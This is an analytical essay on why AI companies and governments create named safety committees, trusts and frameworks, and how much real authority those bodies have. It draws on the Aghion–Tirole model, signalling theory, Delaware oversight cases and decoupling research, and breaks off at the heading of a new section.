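# Why AI companies and governments create named safety bodies and frameworks, and how much authority they have

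## What are these safety bodies and frameworks, and what would count as real authority?

AI safety bodies are named committees, boards, councils, trusts, teams and institutes with a stated role in keeping artificial intelligence safe. Many belong to the few companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments run other safety bodies. Companies also publish safety frameworks, documents that state which model capabilities will trigger which safeguards, and who decides.

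An AI company decides whether to train a more capable model, whether to use a finished model inside the company (internal deployment), and whether to release it to customers (external deployment). A safety body might be able to stop any of these, or it might only be able to advise the person who can. Outsiders usually can't tell which from the body's name.

### Seven kinds of structure

Companies use words like "board" and "council" loosely. Going by who sits on them and what they do, the structures come in seven kinds.

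- A board committee is a group of directors with a particular task. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and has the right to halt a release, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.
- An internal review group consists of employees who examine the evidence on a model's risks before management acts. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or his delegate then decides.
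- A trust that elects directors has a say over who governs the company without governing it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, with places for five trustees who have no financial stake, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors.
- An outside advisory council is a panel of people from universities, other firms or civil society whom a company invites to give opinions. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, of 2019, had eight members.
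- A written framework is a document and has no members at all, though it usually assigns decisions to people who do sit on a body. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sets capability thresholds: levels of dangerous ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards.
- An industry body is an organisation that competitors run together. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Their model, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.
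- A government institute is a public office that studies and tests models. The UK's AI Security Institute is one.

Several of these bodies and frameworks can affect a single release. At OpenAI, the company's framework sets the thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group advises, the chief executive decides, and the Safety and Security Committee may step in.

### From 2014 to December 2026

- January 2014: Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, and according to press reports of the time agreed to create an ethics board as part of the deal.
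- 2019: Google announced its outside council and closed it a week later. Facebook, now Meta, founded the Oversight Board, which rules on what users may post.
- June 2022: Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, resigned. Axon had announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) recount in *How to design an AI ethics board*.
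- September 2023: Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy and described its trust in public.
- November 2023: The British government launched its institute, under the name AI Safety Institute. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back four days later.
- May 2024: OpenAI formed the SSC. At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks.
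- October 2025: OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation under the Foundation's control. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, it accepted that the SSC may halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- September 2026: OpenAI confirmed on the 15th that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on unnamed sources, put the hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027. On the 29th six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Among its four voluntary commitments, which the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* summarises, is an independent board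 committee to receive safety reports.
- November 2026: Anthropic became a publicly traded company on the 19th. On the 30th it put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.
- 3 December 2026: The Accord's signatories agreed with American officials to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a first compliance review by a board committee by 31 January 2027. The dates come from a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

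Most of these entries record the founding of a body or the making of a promise. In two of them, at Axon in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, overseers openly opposed management, and most of those overseers were soon gone. OpenAI is a less clear example because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, led to Sam Altman's dismissal. Anthropic's delay is real restraint, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it as the company's own proactive choice, so it isn't by itself evidence that any safety body can make Anthropic wait.

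### Formal authority and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. A charter, contract or law can confer formal authority. In the paper's model, real authority depends mostly on who has the relevant information.

The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who works for her. One of the paper's examples is a board of directors and its management, so the model also applies fairly well to a safety body with a veto and the managers who want to release an AI model. At the start, neither side knows which of several possible projects is any good, but each can put effort into finding out. The body learns the facts itself with probability E, and the managers learn them with probability e.

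If the body knows the facts, it chooses the option it likes best, whatever the managers propose. If only the managers know, they propose their favourite and the body accepts it, because it can't identify a better option and the managers' favourite benefits it on average. If neither knows, nothing goes ahead. So the managers in effect decide with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that they know the facts and the body doesn't, although they have no right to decide.

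Suppose the body is a part-time committee with E = 0.2, and the managers have e = 0.9. The managers then decide 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases. If the committee hires its own evaluators and raises E to 0.7, the managers' share drops to 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%, even though the charter hasn't changed.

| Case | E | e | Body decides | Managers decide | Nobody knows enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time committee | 0.2 | 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
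| Committee with its own evaluators | 0.7 | 0.9 | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| The same, after managers cut back their effort | 0.7 | 0.34 | 70% | 10% | 20% |

The last row is included because the 27% was calculated with e fixed, while in the full model e falls when E rises. Managers keep investigating until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is what they gain from getting their favourite project. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.7 cuts (1 − E)b from 0.8b to 0.3b. If the cost grows with the square of effort, for example, e drops from 0.9 to about 0.34. Aghion and Tirole treat this lost initiative as the main drawback of close supervision. The effect is probably weaker in an AI company, since managers have to understand their AI models to sell them.

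In the same equations, the body's own effort depends on α, the fraction of its best outcome that it can expect when managers get their way. The higher α is, and the better informed the managers are, the less reason the body has to investigate for itself. A committee that trusts management will therefore tend to have a low E, which is fine as long as the trust is deserved.

The body also can't count on management to fill the gap. Let β be the fraction of their best outcome that managers can expect when the body gets its way. In the model, managers gain from making the body's investigations easier only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.9, managers must expect more than 90% of their best outcome, which requires the two sides to agree almost completely. A committee that relies on management's briefings should therefore expect them to be least informative where the two sides' interests diverge.

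Aghion and Tirole also identify circumstances that shift real authority to the agent. One is overload, when a principal oversees too many matters to study each one. Another is urgency, because a short deadline makes a cursory review more likely. Both seem to describe a busy committee in the week before a launch.

One limit of the model is that its principal can pick any project, whereas a safety body can usually only refuse one or send it back. A more serious limit, flagged in a footnote, is that the rubber-stamping result assumes an uninformed principal would rather have the managers' favourite than nothing. If one of the options would do her real harm, she can withhold approval until the agent shows her evidence she can check that rules it out. A body worried about catastrophe is much closer to this position, because it prefers no release to a bad one. So a body that knows little can still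 have some power if it is willing to treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse.

The model leaves out two other things that weaken a safety body's authority. It treats each side as either fully informed or uninformed, while tests of a frontier AI system tend to leave both sides half-informed and arguing about what the results mean. It also treats the principal's right to decide as secure, so nobody can fire her for using it. OpenAI's directors used their formal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but reversed the decision four days later under pressure from employees and investors.

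### Seven tests of authority

Most of the questions worth asking about a particular body follow from the model and from Schuett and colleagues' catalogue of the choices a company faces when it designs an AI ethics board. They cover the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources, and decline to recommend a single best design. Seven questions matter most for authority.

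A safety body's authority depends partly on whether it can veto decisions or only advise on them. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding power, Meta's Oversight Board, and that power covered content moderation. A contract could also give an ethics board something in between, for instance by letting the company's directors override it only by the same majority that the ethics board had reached. Even a purely advisory body has some influence, because its members can go public or resign, and employees can threaten to leave.

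A safety body's authority depends on which decisions it covers. A veto over release doesn't cover training, or a model that the company already uses internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework that separates these decisions. The company must restrict deployment if its deployment safeguards fall short, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if its security falls short. The graders gave that company 75% for its go/no-go rules, 90% for having a risk committee at management level and 0% for naming a person responsible for each key risk. These scores are for the framework's text, so a company could get the 90% with a committee that never refuses anything.

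E in the model stands for where a body gets its information. Employees on an internal body can ask colleagues, while an outside body depends largely on what the company chooses to share. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold facts, delay them or hide the important ones in long documents. They expect internal auditors and outside assurance firms to be the most objective sources. How often a body meets also matters. Axon's board had two official meetings a year and Google's council planned four, and it's hard to see how anyone could follow the development of a frontier model on that schedule.

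A safety body's authority depends partly on who appoints its members, pays them and can remove them. Management can disband an internal body whenever it likes. For outside bodies, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends funding that the company can't take back, and fixed, staggered terms with removal only for cause. Yoshino and Lemos both sit on the Oversight Board, so they are recommending something close to their own arrangements. Even so, a company can discipline overseers through money and reappointment without changing their formal powers.

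A safety body's authority depends partly on what happens when it does nothing. If the company needs prior approval, it has to wait, but if managers can proceed unless someone stops them, silence amounts to consent. Aghion and Tirole call the second arrangement contingent delegation. In their model, the principal stops a project only when the stakes are large, because stopping one already under way is costly. Schuett and colleagues note that a high quorum or majority requirement can bias a board towards inaction, and that a board which can meet only at the company's request can't respond to an emergency. Whether inaction favours caution depends on the default, so a demanding quorum strengthens a body whose approval the company needs but severely weakens one that has to vote to stop something.

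One test of authority is whether people outside the company can see the decisions. Yoshino and Lemos want decisions published with reasons, and they want the company to reply publicly even to advice it is free to ignore. This may be the most important test for an advisory body, because embarrassing the company is almost the only sanction it has, and that works only if people know what advice the company ignored.

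One test of real authority is whether an outsider can enforce the commitments. Schuett and colleagues point out that even with a binding contract, an ethics board can't make the company obey, and the worst legal consequence of a breach is contractual liability. Rights written into a company's charter or attached to a special class of shares are typically easier to enforce. The White House Accord is weak by this test because its commitments are voluntary.

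The number of safety bodies a company has is a poor guide to how much they restrain it. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription*, an opinion post about corporate AI governance in general, criticizes a consultants' white paper that recommends at least seven oversight structures. The post argues that with so many reviewers, each assumes another has done the hard checking, and nobody answers for the result. Its main complaint, however, is that such a company can't get anything approved, which a safety advocate might find acceptable. Aghion and Tirole's model gives some support to the worry about reviewers relying on each other. When several principals share the benefit of good oversight, each has less reason to work at it, and under fairly ordinary assumptions about effort, the group as a whole learns less. But Aghion and Tirole also observe that principals with conflicting aims and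 separate vetoes may investigate harder and block more.

### A veto that nobody has used

If a committee has had the power to stop releases for several years and has never used it, that record alone is not enough to tell whether its authority is real. Critics will say the committee approves whatever it is given, while the company may reply that the committee's power has deterred anyone from bringing it an unsafe model.

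In the model, an overruling happens only when both sides know the facts and want different things. The simplest version has two worthwhile projects and an even chance that both sides prefer the same one. If managers always proposed what they wanted, the part-time committee would overrule them in 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 9%, of cases, and the committee with its own evaluators would do so in about 32%. But once managers expect a refusal, they stop asking, and the count falls towards zero just when the committee's control is greatest. The count is also zero for a committee that never investigates anything (E = 0).

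Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrulings as one way to measure real authority, but say the count needs correcting for this kind of self-censorship. Another innocent explanation they give for a low count is that a superior may deliberately let small matters pass to keep a reputation for intervening only in important ones. This differs from rubber-stamping because she knows what she is letting through. The two sides may also have agreed every time.

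The events before a formal vote can show whether a committee's veto matters. If managers delayed a launch or added a safeguard after the committee asked questions, the veto probably had some influence. If the committee has no staff and first saw the evaluation results a day before launch, the veto probably had none. Aghion and Tirole propose using questionnaires, checking whose interests past decisions served, and finding out who gets courted in the organisation. Courting is evidence of authority because product managers have no reason to lobby a committee that can't hurt them.

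The companies hold nearly all of this evidence. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", because the law doesn't require companies to publish much about it.

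## Why do AI companies create them?

AI companies usually set up safety bodies for several reasons at once, and sometimes just because companies they want to resemble have them. They do so even though a company could let its chief executive decide every release and publish nothing about how those decisions are made. A safety committee also takes up directors' time, and its members may embarrass management by objecting.

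In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI explains that it has a Safety and Security Committee because its models keep getting more capable and it wants recommendations on the safety decisions that come with each step. Many critics don't believe explanations like this. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) describes a literature on "ethics-washing", in which ethics helps a company's reputation while product plans and release schedules drive its decisions. Both accounts can be true of the same committee, since the directors who vote for it may want different things from it.

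### Tying one's own hands

People sometimes gain by giving up an option. This is a central idea of the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which argues that a negotiator who can't make concessions may get better terms than one who can. Similar reasoning applies to a company that doesn't trust its own future judgement. Its managers may sincerely intend to hold back a dangerous model, but also foresee that when they have to decide, a rival will have just launched a product, investors will be impatient, and the test results will allow a hopeful reading. If they give someone else a veto beforehand, they needn't rely on their own resolve.

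The arrangement fails if managers can take the veto back as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Douglass North and Barry Weingast, in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), used the same idea to explain England's public finances. Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend and then delayed repayment, so lenders were wary. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer change the terms of its loans without Parliament's consent. Lenders now expected repayment, and the government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The new king had reason to take Parliament seriously because it had just replaced his predecessor, and Parliament represented many of the people whose money was at stake. By contrast, a safety body's members can rarely dismiss the chief executive, and they usually lose nothing personally if the chief executive ignores them.

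Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the clearest attempts by an AI company to bind itself. Semafor reports that under the policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. But Anthropic had written the policy itself and could change it, and in February 2026 it switched to more flexible responses. A board member contrasted these with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", an allusion to Odysseus, who ordered his sailors to ignore him when he begged to be untied.

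One executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Critics tend to underrate this argument. A commitment can protect a company against its own temptations, but the company's restraint may achieve little if a rival builds the dangerous model anyway. Still, Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing means falling behind.

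### What outsiders can infer from a veto

A veto can also benefit a company because of what other people conclude from it. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered employers who can't observe an applicant's ability. They can learn about it from a degree, even one that taught the applicant nothing, provided that able people find the degree easier to get. Recruits, customers and regulators face a similar problem when they judge how careful an AI company is.

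Suppose a company gains 6 units of benefit from being believed to be cautious. A cautious firm loses only 2 units by accepting a real veto over releases, because it would have held back most of the refused models anyway. A reckless firm loses 10 units from the same veto because it misses more launches. Either firm loses 0.1 units by setting up a committee with no power, which takes only some meetings and a web page.

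| If outsiders believe the signal | Cautious firm | Reckless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Real veto | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Powerless committee | 6 − 0.1 = 5.9 | 6 − 0.1 = 5.9 |

Only the cautious firm gains from a real veto, so outsiders who see one can infer that the firm is cautious. Both firms would gain from the powerless committee, so both set one up, and outsiders learn nothing from it. Outsiders therefore have no reason to keep granting the full 6. The firms may still keep their committees, because a firm without one would look worse than the rest.

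This assumes that outsiders can tell the two kinds of body apart. If they can't, the veto earns no more trust than the committee and costs 1.9 more, so even the cautious firm chooses the committee. The cautious firm may also choose the committee if outsiders already trust most firms. Suppose they think 80% of firms are cautious, and so give any firm with a committee 80% of the full benefit. The committee then nets 4.7, compared with 4 for a real veto.

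The reckless firm's cost of 10 also has to be unavoidable. If that firm could win trust with a veto and abolish the veto after bearing a fifth of that cost, it would net 6 − 2 = 4, the same as the cautious firm. A veto is therefore informative only if the company can't easily withdraw it, which brings back the problem of commitment.

The veto held by OpenAI's committee could be the kind of signal that requires a company to give something up, but outsiders can't tell from the company's 2024 announcement how often the committee would use it.

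It is easier for a company to write about safety than to set up a safety committee. Wilfley and colleagues counted terms in 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found that "safe" and its variants rose from 64 uses in 2022 to 687 in 2024, while "ethics" and its variants never appeared more than seven times in a year. They interpret this vocabulary as a way of shaping what counts as responsible conduct. However, the counts don't adjust for how much OpenAI published each year, and they are very little evidence of how cautious the company is, since a reckless firm could write "safety" as often as a cautious one.

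### Forestalling stricter law

A company may adopt voluntary limits to avoid a stricter law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest in which the public has to spend time and money to get a law passed. Companies can deter the public from campaigning by making voluntary improvements first, since these leave less for the law to achieve.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and gains 6 overall. If companies voluntarily take precautions worth 6, the law would add only 4, and the campaign is no longer worth its cost. The public is then as well off as it would have been after a successful campaign, and the companies avoid the strictest rules. But if campaigning costs 9, precautions worth 1 are enough, so an industry can prevent regulation with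 weaker precautions when its opponents find it hard to organise.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals where membership of conservation groups grew. The researchers treated that growth as a sign that the threat of regulation was rising. A company can therefore change what it does even when its motive is to avoid regulation, so finding this motive behind a safety body doesn't show that the body has no effect.

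American factories must publicly report their toxic releases, so outsiders can check whether pollution has really fallen. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for an AI safety committee's influence. If the public mistakes a powerless committee for precautions worth 6, it gives up the law and gets nothing in return.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) likewise describes self-regulation as a way to persuade legislators that an industry can police itself. Lenox allows that owners of a tightly held private firm might sacrifice profit for the public good. That explanation could have fit Anthropic for some years, but it fits less well now that anyone can buy the company's shares.

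The motives behind the White House Accord of September 2026 are harder to interpret. AI Central, an opinion newsletter, argues that the signatories already had all four of the controls they promised. If Congress later makes those controls law, smaller rivals will have to pay for what the signatories already have. This theory, that the companies want to shape regulation rather than prevent it, fits better with the fact that several of them had just been asking for binding federal rules. But a company that sincerely feared being undercut by less careful competitors would also ask for binding rules. Anthropic raised roughly this concern about unilateral commitments.

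Weak voluntary agreements have another possible explanation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) presents a model in which governments resort to them because political opposition has ruled out anything stronger. On this view, the Accord didn't prevent a strict law, because none was coming.

### Directors' duty to watch central risks

Company law gives directors a reason to form a safety committee even if they don't care about AI risk. The relevant law is mostly Delaware's, because many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, are incorporated there. It lets shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee the company.

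*In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996) set out the modern form of this duty. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after investigations into whether it paid doctors to refer patients, and shareholders wanted its directors to cover the loss. Allen, the judge, thought their claim very weak, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system they judge adequate to give them the information they need.

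The shareholders, who were suing over poor oversight, had first asked some of the directors to give up stock options. They dropped that demand in negotiation, and the settlement instead required a Compliance and Ethics Committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year. Allen, the judge, approved the settlement because the claims were so weak, but he remarked that the change wasn't very significant because the board already had a working compliance committee.

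*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding where a risk is central to the business. The case arose from a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell Creameries ice cream that killed three people. According to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019), Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations, kept sanitation manuals and hired outside auditors. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the suit proceed, because the complaint supported an inference that the board itself had made no good-faith effort to monitor food safety. The board had no food-safety committee and no procedure for regular reports. Jones Day's law firm commentary *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) denies that the ruling was a major change. Companies nonetheless got practical advice from the case, such as the checklist in Food Safety News' *The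 Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (2019), which begins with forming a board committee.

*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) applied the same reasoning to the two crashes of the 737 MAX. Zurn ruled before any trial, so she took the facts from the shareholders' complaint. According to the complaint, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, and when the board approved the 737 MAX in 2011, no director asked how its larger engines would affect safety. Boeing's lawyers pointed to slides that called safety an "enduring value", but Zurn held that such taglines fell short of real oversight.

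Directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. A safety committee is good protection against the first charge, though Zurn says that the structures missing at Blue Bell aren't a compulsory list. It gives less protection against the second, because warnings that reach a committee leave a record that its members knew about them. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* concludes from a recent case about the credit bureau TransUnion that adopting an oversight framework is only a first step.

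Shareholder suits over failed oversight pose a real but modest threat to directors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight shows the bad faith that liability requires. According to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a claim against Meta's leadership that reached trial in July 2025 was perhaps the first of this kind involving a public company's director to do so. Even so, a suit that survives a motion to dismiss can give shareholders access to the company's internal records, which directors would rather avoid.

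Applying this to an AI developer takes some inference. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that a board can't rely on whatever management chooses to report about a critical risk, and notes that a 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to senior executives. But it is about companies that adopt AI, and Matera's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is about companies that use AI to monitor themselves. Heavy regulation of food and aircraft safety also helped the shareholders' case, while rules for frontier models are newer and less extensive. A cautious company lawyer would probably still recommend a committee, since it's an inexpensive way to reduce legal risk.

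The duty gives directors a reason to learn about risks, but much less reason to refuse a release. Allen said directors aren't liable for a decision merely because a judge thinks it stupid, as long as they reached it by a rational process or in good faith. If a board hears a serious warning about a model, discusses it honestly and releases the model anyway, it has probably met this duty, provided the release breaks no law.

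### After a crisis

Companies often announce safety bodies when something has just gone wrong. Comparing dates gives a rough test of how often.

| Body | Date | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Caremark's new compliance committee | June 1995 | Two indictments the previous summer |
| DeepMind's ethics board | January 2014 | Google's purchase of DeepMind; no known incident |
| Boeing's aircraft safety committee | April 2019 | A second fatal crash in March |
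| Anthropic's trust and first scaling policy, made public | September 2023 | No known incident at Anthropic; a British summit on AI safety was six weeks away |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | May 2024 | Two leading safety researchers had resigned that month |
| Board committees promised in the White House Accord | September 2026 | A series of incidents involving AI agents |

Four of the six bodies in the table followed trouble, but the sample is poor. Caremark and Boeing are included because shareholders sued, and shareholders sue after disasters. In September 2026, incidents were so frequent that almost any announcement would have followed one. The bodies at DeepMind and Anthropic show that a company can create such a body without a scandal.

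Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in mid-May 2024, and Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI announced the committee about two weeks later. The timing doesn't show whether the company had learned from the criticism or wanted better headlines, because either motive would have led it to act quickly.

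A body's remit doesn't show very well either whether a company is learning from its critics or trying to quiet them. OpenAI gave the committee 90 days to review its safety processes, which a company would do for either reason. A company's actions after attention fades are better evidence. In September 2024 OpenAI said the committee would become an independent body of the board and described its authority to delay releases, which went further than a quick response to bad publicity required. This counts somewhat in favour of learning, although OpenAI still had plenty of critics to answer. At Boeing, according to the complaint, the new committee was the first on the board to ask formally what had caused the crashes, which also looks like learning but is what a lawyer would have advised too.

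### Getting knowledge to the people who decide

Even without an outside audience, a company needs a way to bring warnings to its leaders. In the summer of 2018, a long-serving manager at Boeing's 737 factory wrote to a superior that "all my internal warning bells are going off". He raised his concerns at a meeting, without result, and retired soon afterwards. Boeing had a Safety Review Board for safety reports, but it answered to middle managers and had no channel to the directors, who received none of the employees' complaints.

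OpenAI says it made its 2024 changes because its work had become more complex, with many teams contributing to the safety of each model. It planned a single framework with clear criteria for launches and reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to connect them better. In Aghion and Tirole's model, pooling what these teams know should raise E, the chance that the overseers learn the facts for themselves.

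Critics reply that such a process can become an end in itself. Wilfley and colleagues cite research on "ethics owners", employees responsible for ethics inside technology companies, who treat ethics as procedures to manage and lose sight of it as a moral limit. That can happen even in a sincere company. Still, a company has little need to advertise a group that exists only to organise expertise, so when it advertises one, it probably has an outside audience in mind too.

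### What a name adds

A company could pursue most of these aims without naming anything, for example by having the full board ask for safety reports and the chief executive consult the same experts informally. But a name makes an arrangement easier for outsiders to refer to. California's attorney general could write the Safety and Security Committee into his memorandum with OpenAI because the committee existed under that name. A named body can also have a chair, a budget and job advertisements, and reporters can ask its members what they thought of a launch.

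People also notice when a named safety body disappears. If a chief executive stops inviting a sceptical researcher to launch meetings, perhaps only that researcher will know. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. When OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, newspapers covered it and could compare the outcome with the promise.

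This attention makes a body harder to abolish, which helps a company that wants to bind itself. It also helps a company that only wants to appear bound, since an impressive name takes almost no effort to create and outsiders see it long before they see any decisions. Even with this attention, a company may still back out. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause even though doing so drew notice from journalists.

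## How can a safety body exist without changing decisions?

A safety body can last for years without affecting any release, as long as people outside the company value its existence and can't see what it does. Sociologists described this pattern in schools and businesses long before AI companies had safety committees. They call it decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal structure or policy and what the organisation does or achieves.

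### Having what a responsible company has

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations take on departments and procedures partly because society has come to regard them as proper. They doubted the standard explanation, which was that organisations have so many because complicated work needs coordinating. They call such a belief in a department's properness a "myth", meaning that people accept it without checking whether the department does any good. The belief may still be true.

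Workplace safety is among their examples. Once laws, unions and public opinion treated it as a recognised field, companies needed safety departments and safety rules. No-smoking signs protected a company from charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforced them. A company might also commission economic analyses that nobody read or believed. If its plans failed, managers could show shareholders that they had followed a prudent procedure. An AI company could use a model's risk report in the same way after an accident.

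Having the expected departments gives an organisation legitimacy, the general belief that its conduct is proper. Legitimacy helps it raise money and avoid awkward questions. But meeting all the departments' formal requirements would often interfere with the work, so organisations keep the departments and avoid looking too closely at what they achieve. Meyer and Rowan call this a "logic of confidence and good faith". Nobody has to lie, because directors assume that the safety staff are doing their jobs and outsiders assume that the directors have checked.

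The theory predicts more of this where outsiders can't easily judge what an organisation produces. Buyers can inspect a car, but it's much harder to tell whether a school has educated its pupils, so schools rely on approved courses and qualified teachers for their reputation. Customers of a frontier AI company can find out in an afternoon whether its model writes good code, but they can't find out whether the company has made a catastrophe less likely. If Meyer and Rowan are right, managers will control product work tightly and take safety work on trust. But they support their theory with reasoning and examples, so it still needs testing.

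### Why companies end up with similar bodies

DiMaggio and Powell (1983) tried to explain why organisations in the same field become so alike. They argued that this can happen when each organisation responds sensibly to uncertainty and outside constraints. They identified three pressures: coercion by governments and others an organisation depends on, imitation of organisations that seem successful, and the norms of professions whose members work across the field.

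All of these are easy to find in AI. OpenAI made commitments about its Safety and Security Committee to California's attorney general while it was restructuring. Sixteen companies promised safety frameworks in Seoul eight months after Anthropic published one. Researchers who change employers bring their ideas of a proper safety process with them, as Jan Leike presumably did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024.

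*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites a count of prominent statements of AI principles, which rose from two in 2014 to 16 in 2018. Imitation could explain the rise, but so could the several scandals in those years that every company had to answer. Imitation is also little evidence of whether a practice works, since hospitals copied hand-washing from one another and it does work. The theory does suggest that companies will copy the parts of a safety body that outsiders can see, like its title and published thresholds, more faithfully than its staffing or its access to test results.

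Companies also have to satisfy several audiences. Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) describes three kinds of legitimacy. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people benefit from it, moral legitimacy when they think it does the right thing, and cognitive legitimacy when they find it so natural that they hardly think to question it. A business customer might accept an AI company because its models are useful, while a legislator might accept it because it has a safety policy.

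People can morally approve of an organisation for its results, its procedures, or having the right kind of structure. Nobody can observe a disaster that didn't happen, so a safety body will probably get most of its credit for its procedures and structure. If safety committees become as ordinary as audit committees, a company may need to have one even if nobody asks what the committee has done.

### Vague laws and visible offices

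A law, which critics often want in place of voluntary safety bodies, can also lead organisations to create symbolic structures. These are visible offices or procedures that signal compliance whether or not they change decisions. Lauren Edelman studied this among American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a national survey of 346 organisations to model when they created anti-discrimination offices and rules. She concluded that a vague law lets employers respond with visible signs of compliance and then largely decide for themselves what compliance means.

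Employers helped to decide the meaning of the law that was supposed to control them, because judges came to accept much of their view of what counted as compliance. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and several colleagues, examined 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat the existence of a grievance procedure or similar structure as a sign that the employer hadn't discriminated, without examining whether it worked.

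A statute requiring "reasonable" precautions against AI catastrophes would leave similar room for interpretation. Companies would point to their committees and frameworks, consultants would call them best practice, and a court might eventually take them as proof of reasonable care. This isn't inevitable, since the judge in the Boeing case examined what the board had actually done rather than relying on the company's safety slogans. A law that named a test and a pass mark would also leave less to interpret, although legislators would struggle to write one that stayed useful for long.

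### Following a policy that doesn't work

A company may skip a safety test it promised to run, or it may run every promised test and be no safer. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell call the first problem policy-practice decoupling, in which an organisation doesn't do what its policy promises. They call the second means-ends decoupling, in which the organisation follows its policy but the policy contributes little to its intended result.

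A company might promise in its safety framework to test every new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If it releases a model untested, an auditor with access to its records can find out. But if it always runs the test, and the questions have little to do with what a weapon-maker would need, the auditor will find full compliance. The safety committee may even delay a launch by two weeks so the test can be finished, which would change a decision without making anyone safer.

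*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) summarises why Bromley and Powell thought means-ends decoupling, in which organisations carry out policies that achieve little, was becoming more common. As outsiders demand more transparency, ignoring a policy looks like a moral failure, so companies have a reason to carry out their policies. Those policies are most likely to achieve little where results are hard to measure, where employees champion an outside cause, and where outside demands follow a different logic from the organisation's main business.

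Frontier safety fits this description at least as well as AI ethics, the field Ali and colleagues were describing. Bromley and Powell also predicted that such organisations would keep adding separate departments and never quite finish reforming. A company may therefore revise its safety framework every few months because it is learning, or it may keep revising without learning anything.

### Buybacks, bonuses and diversity committees

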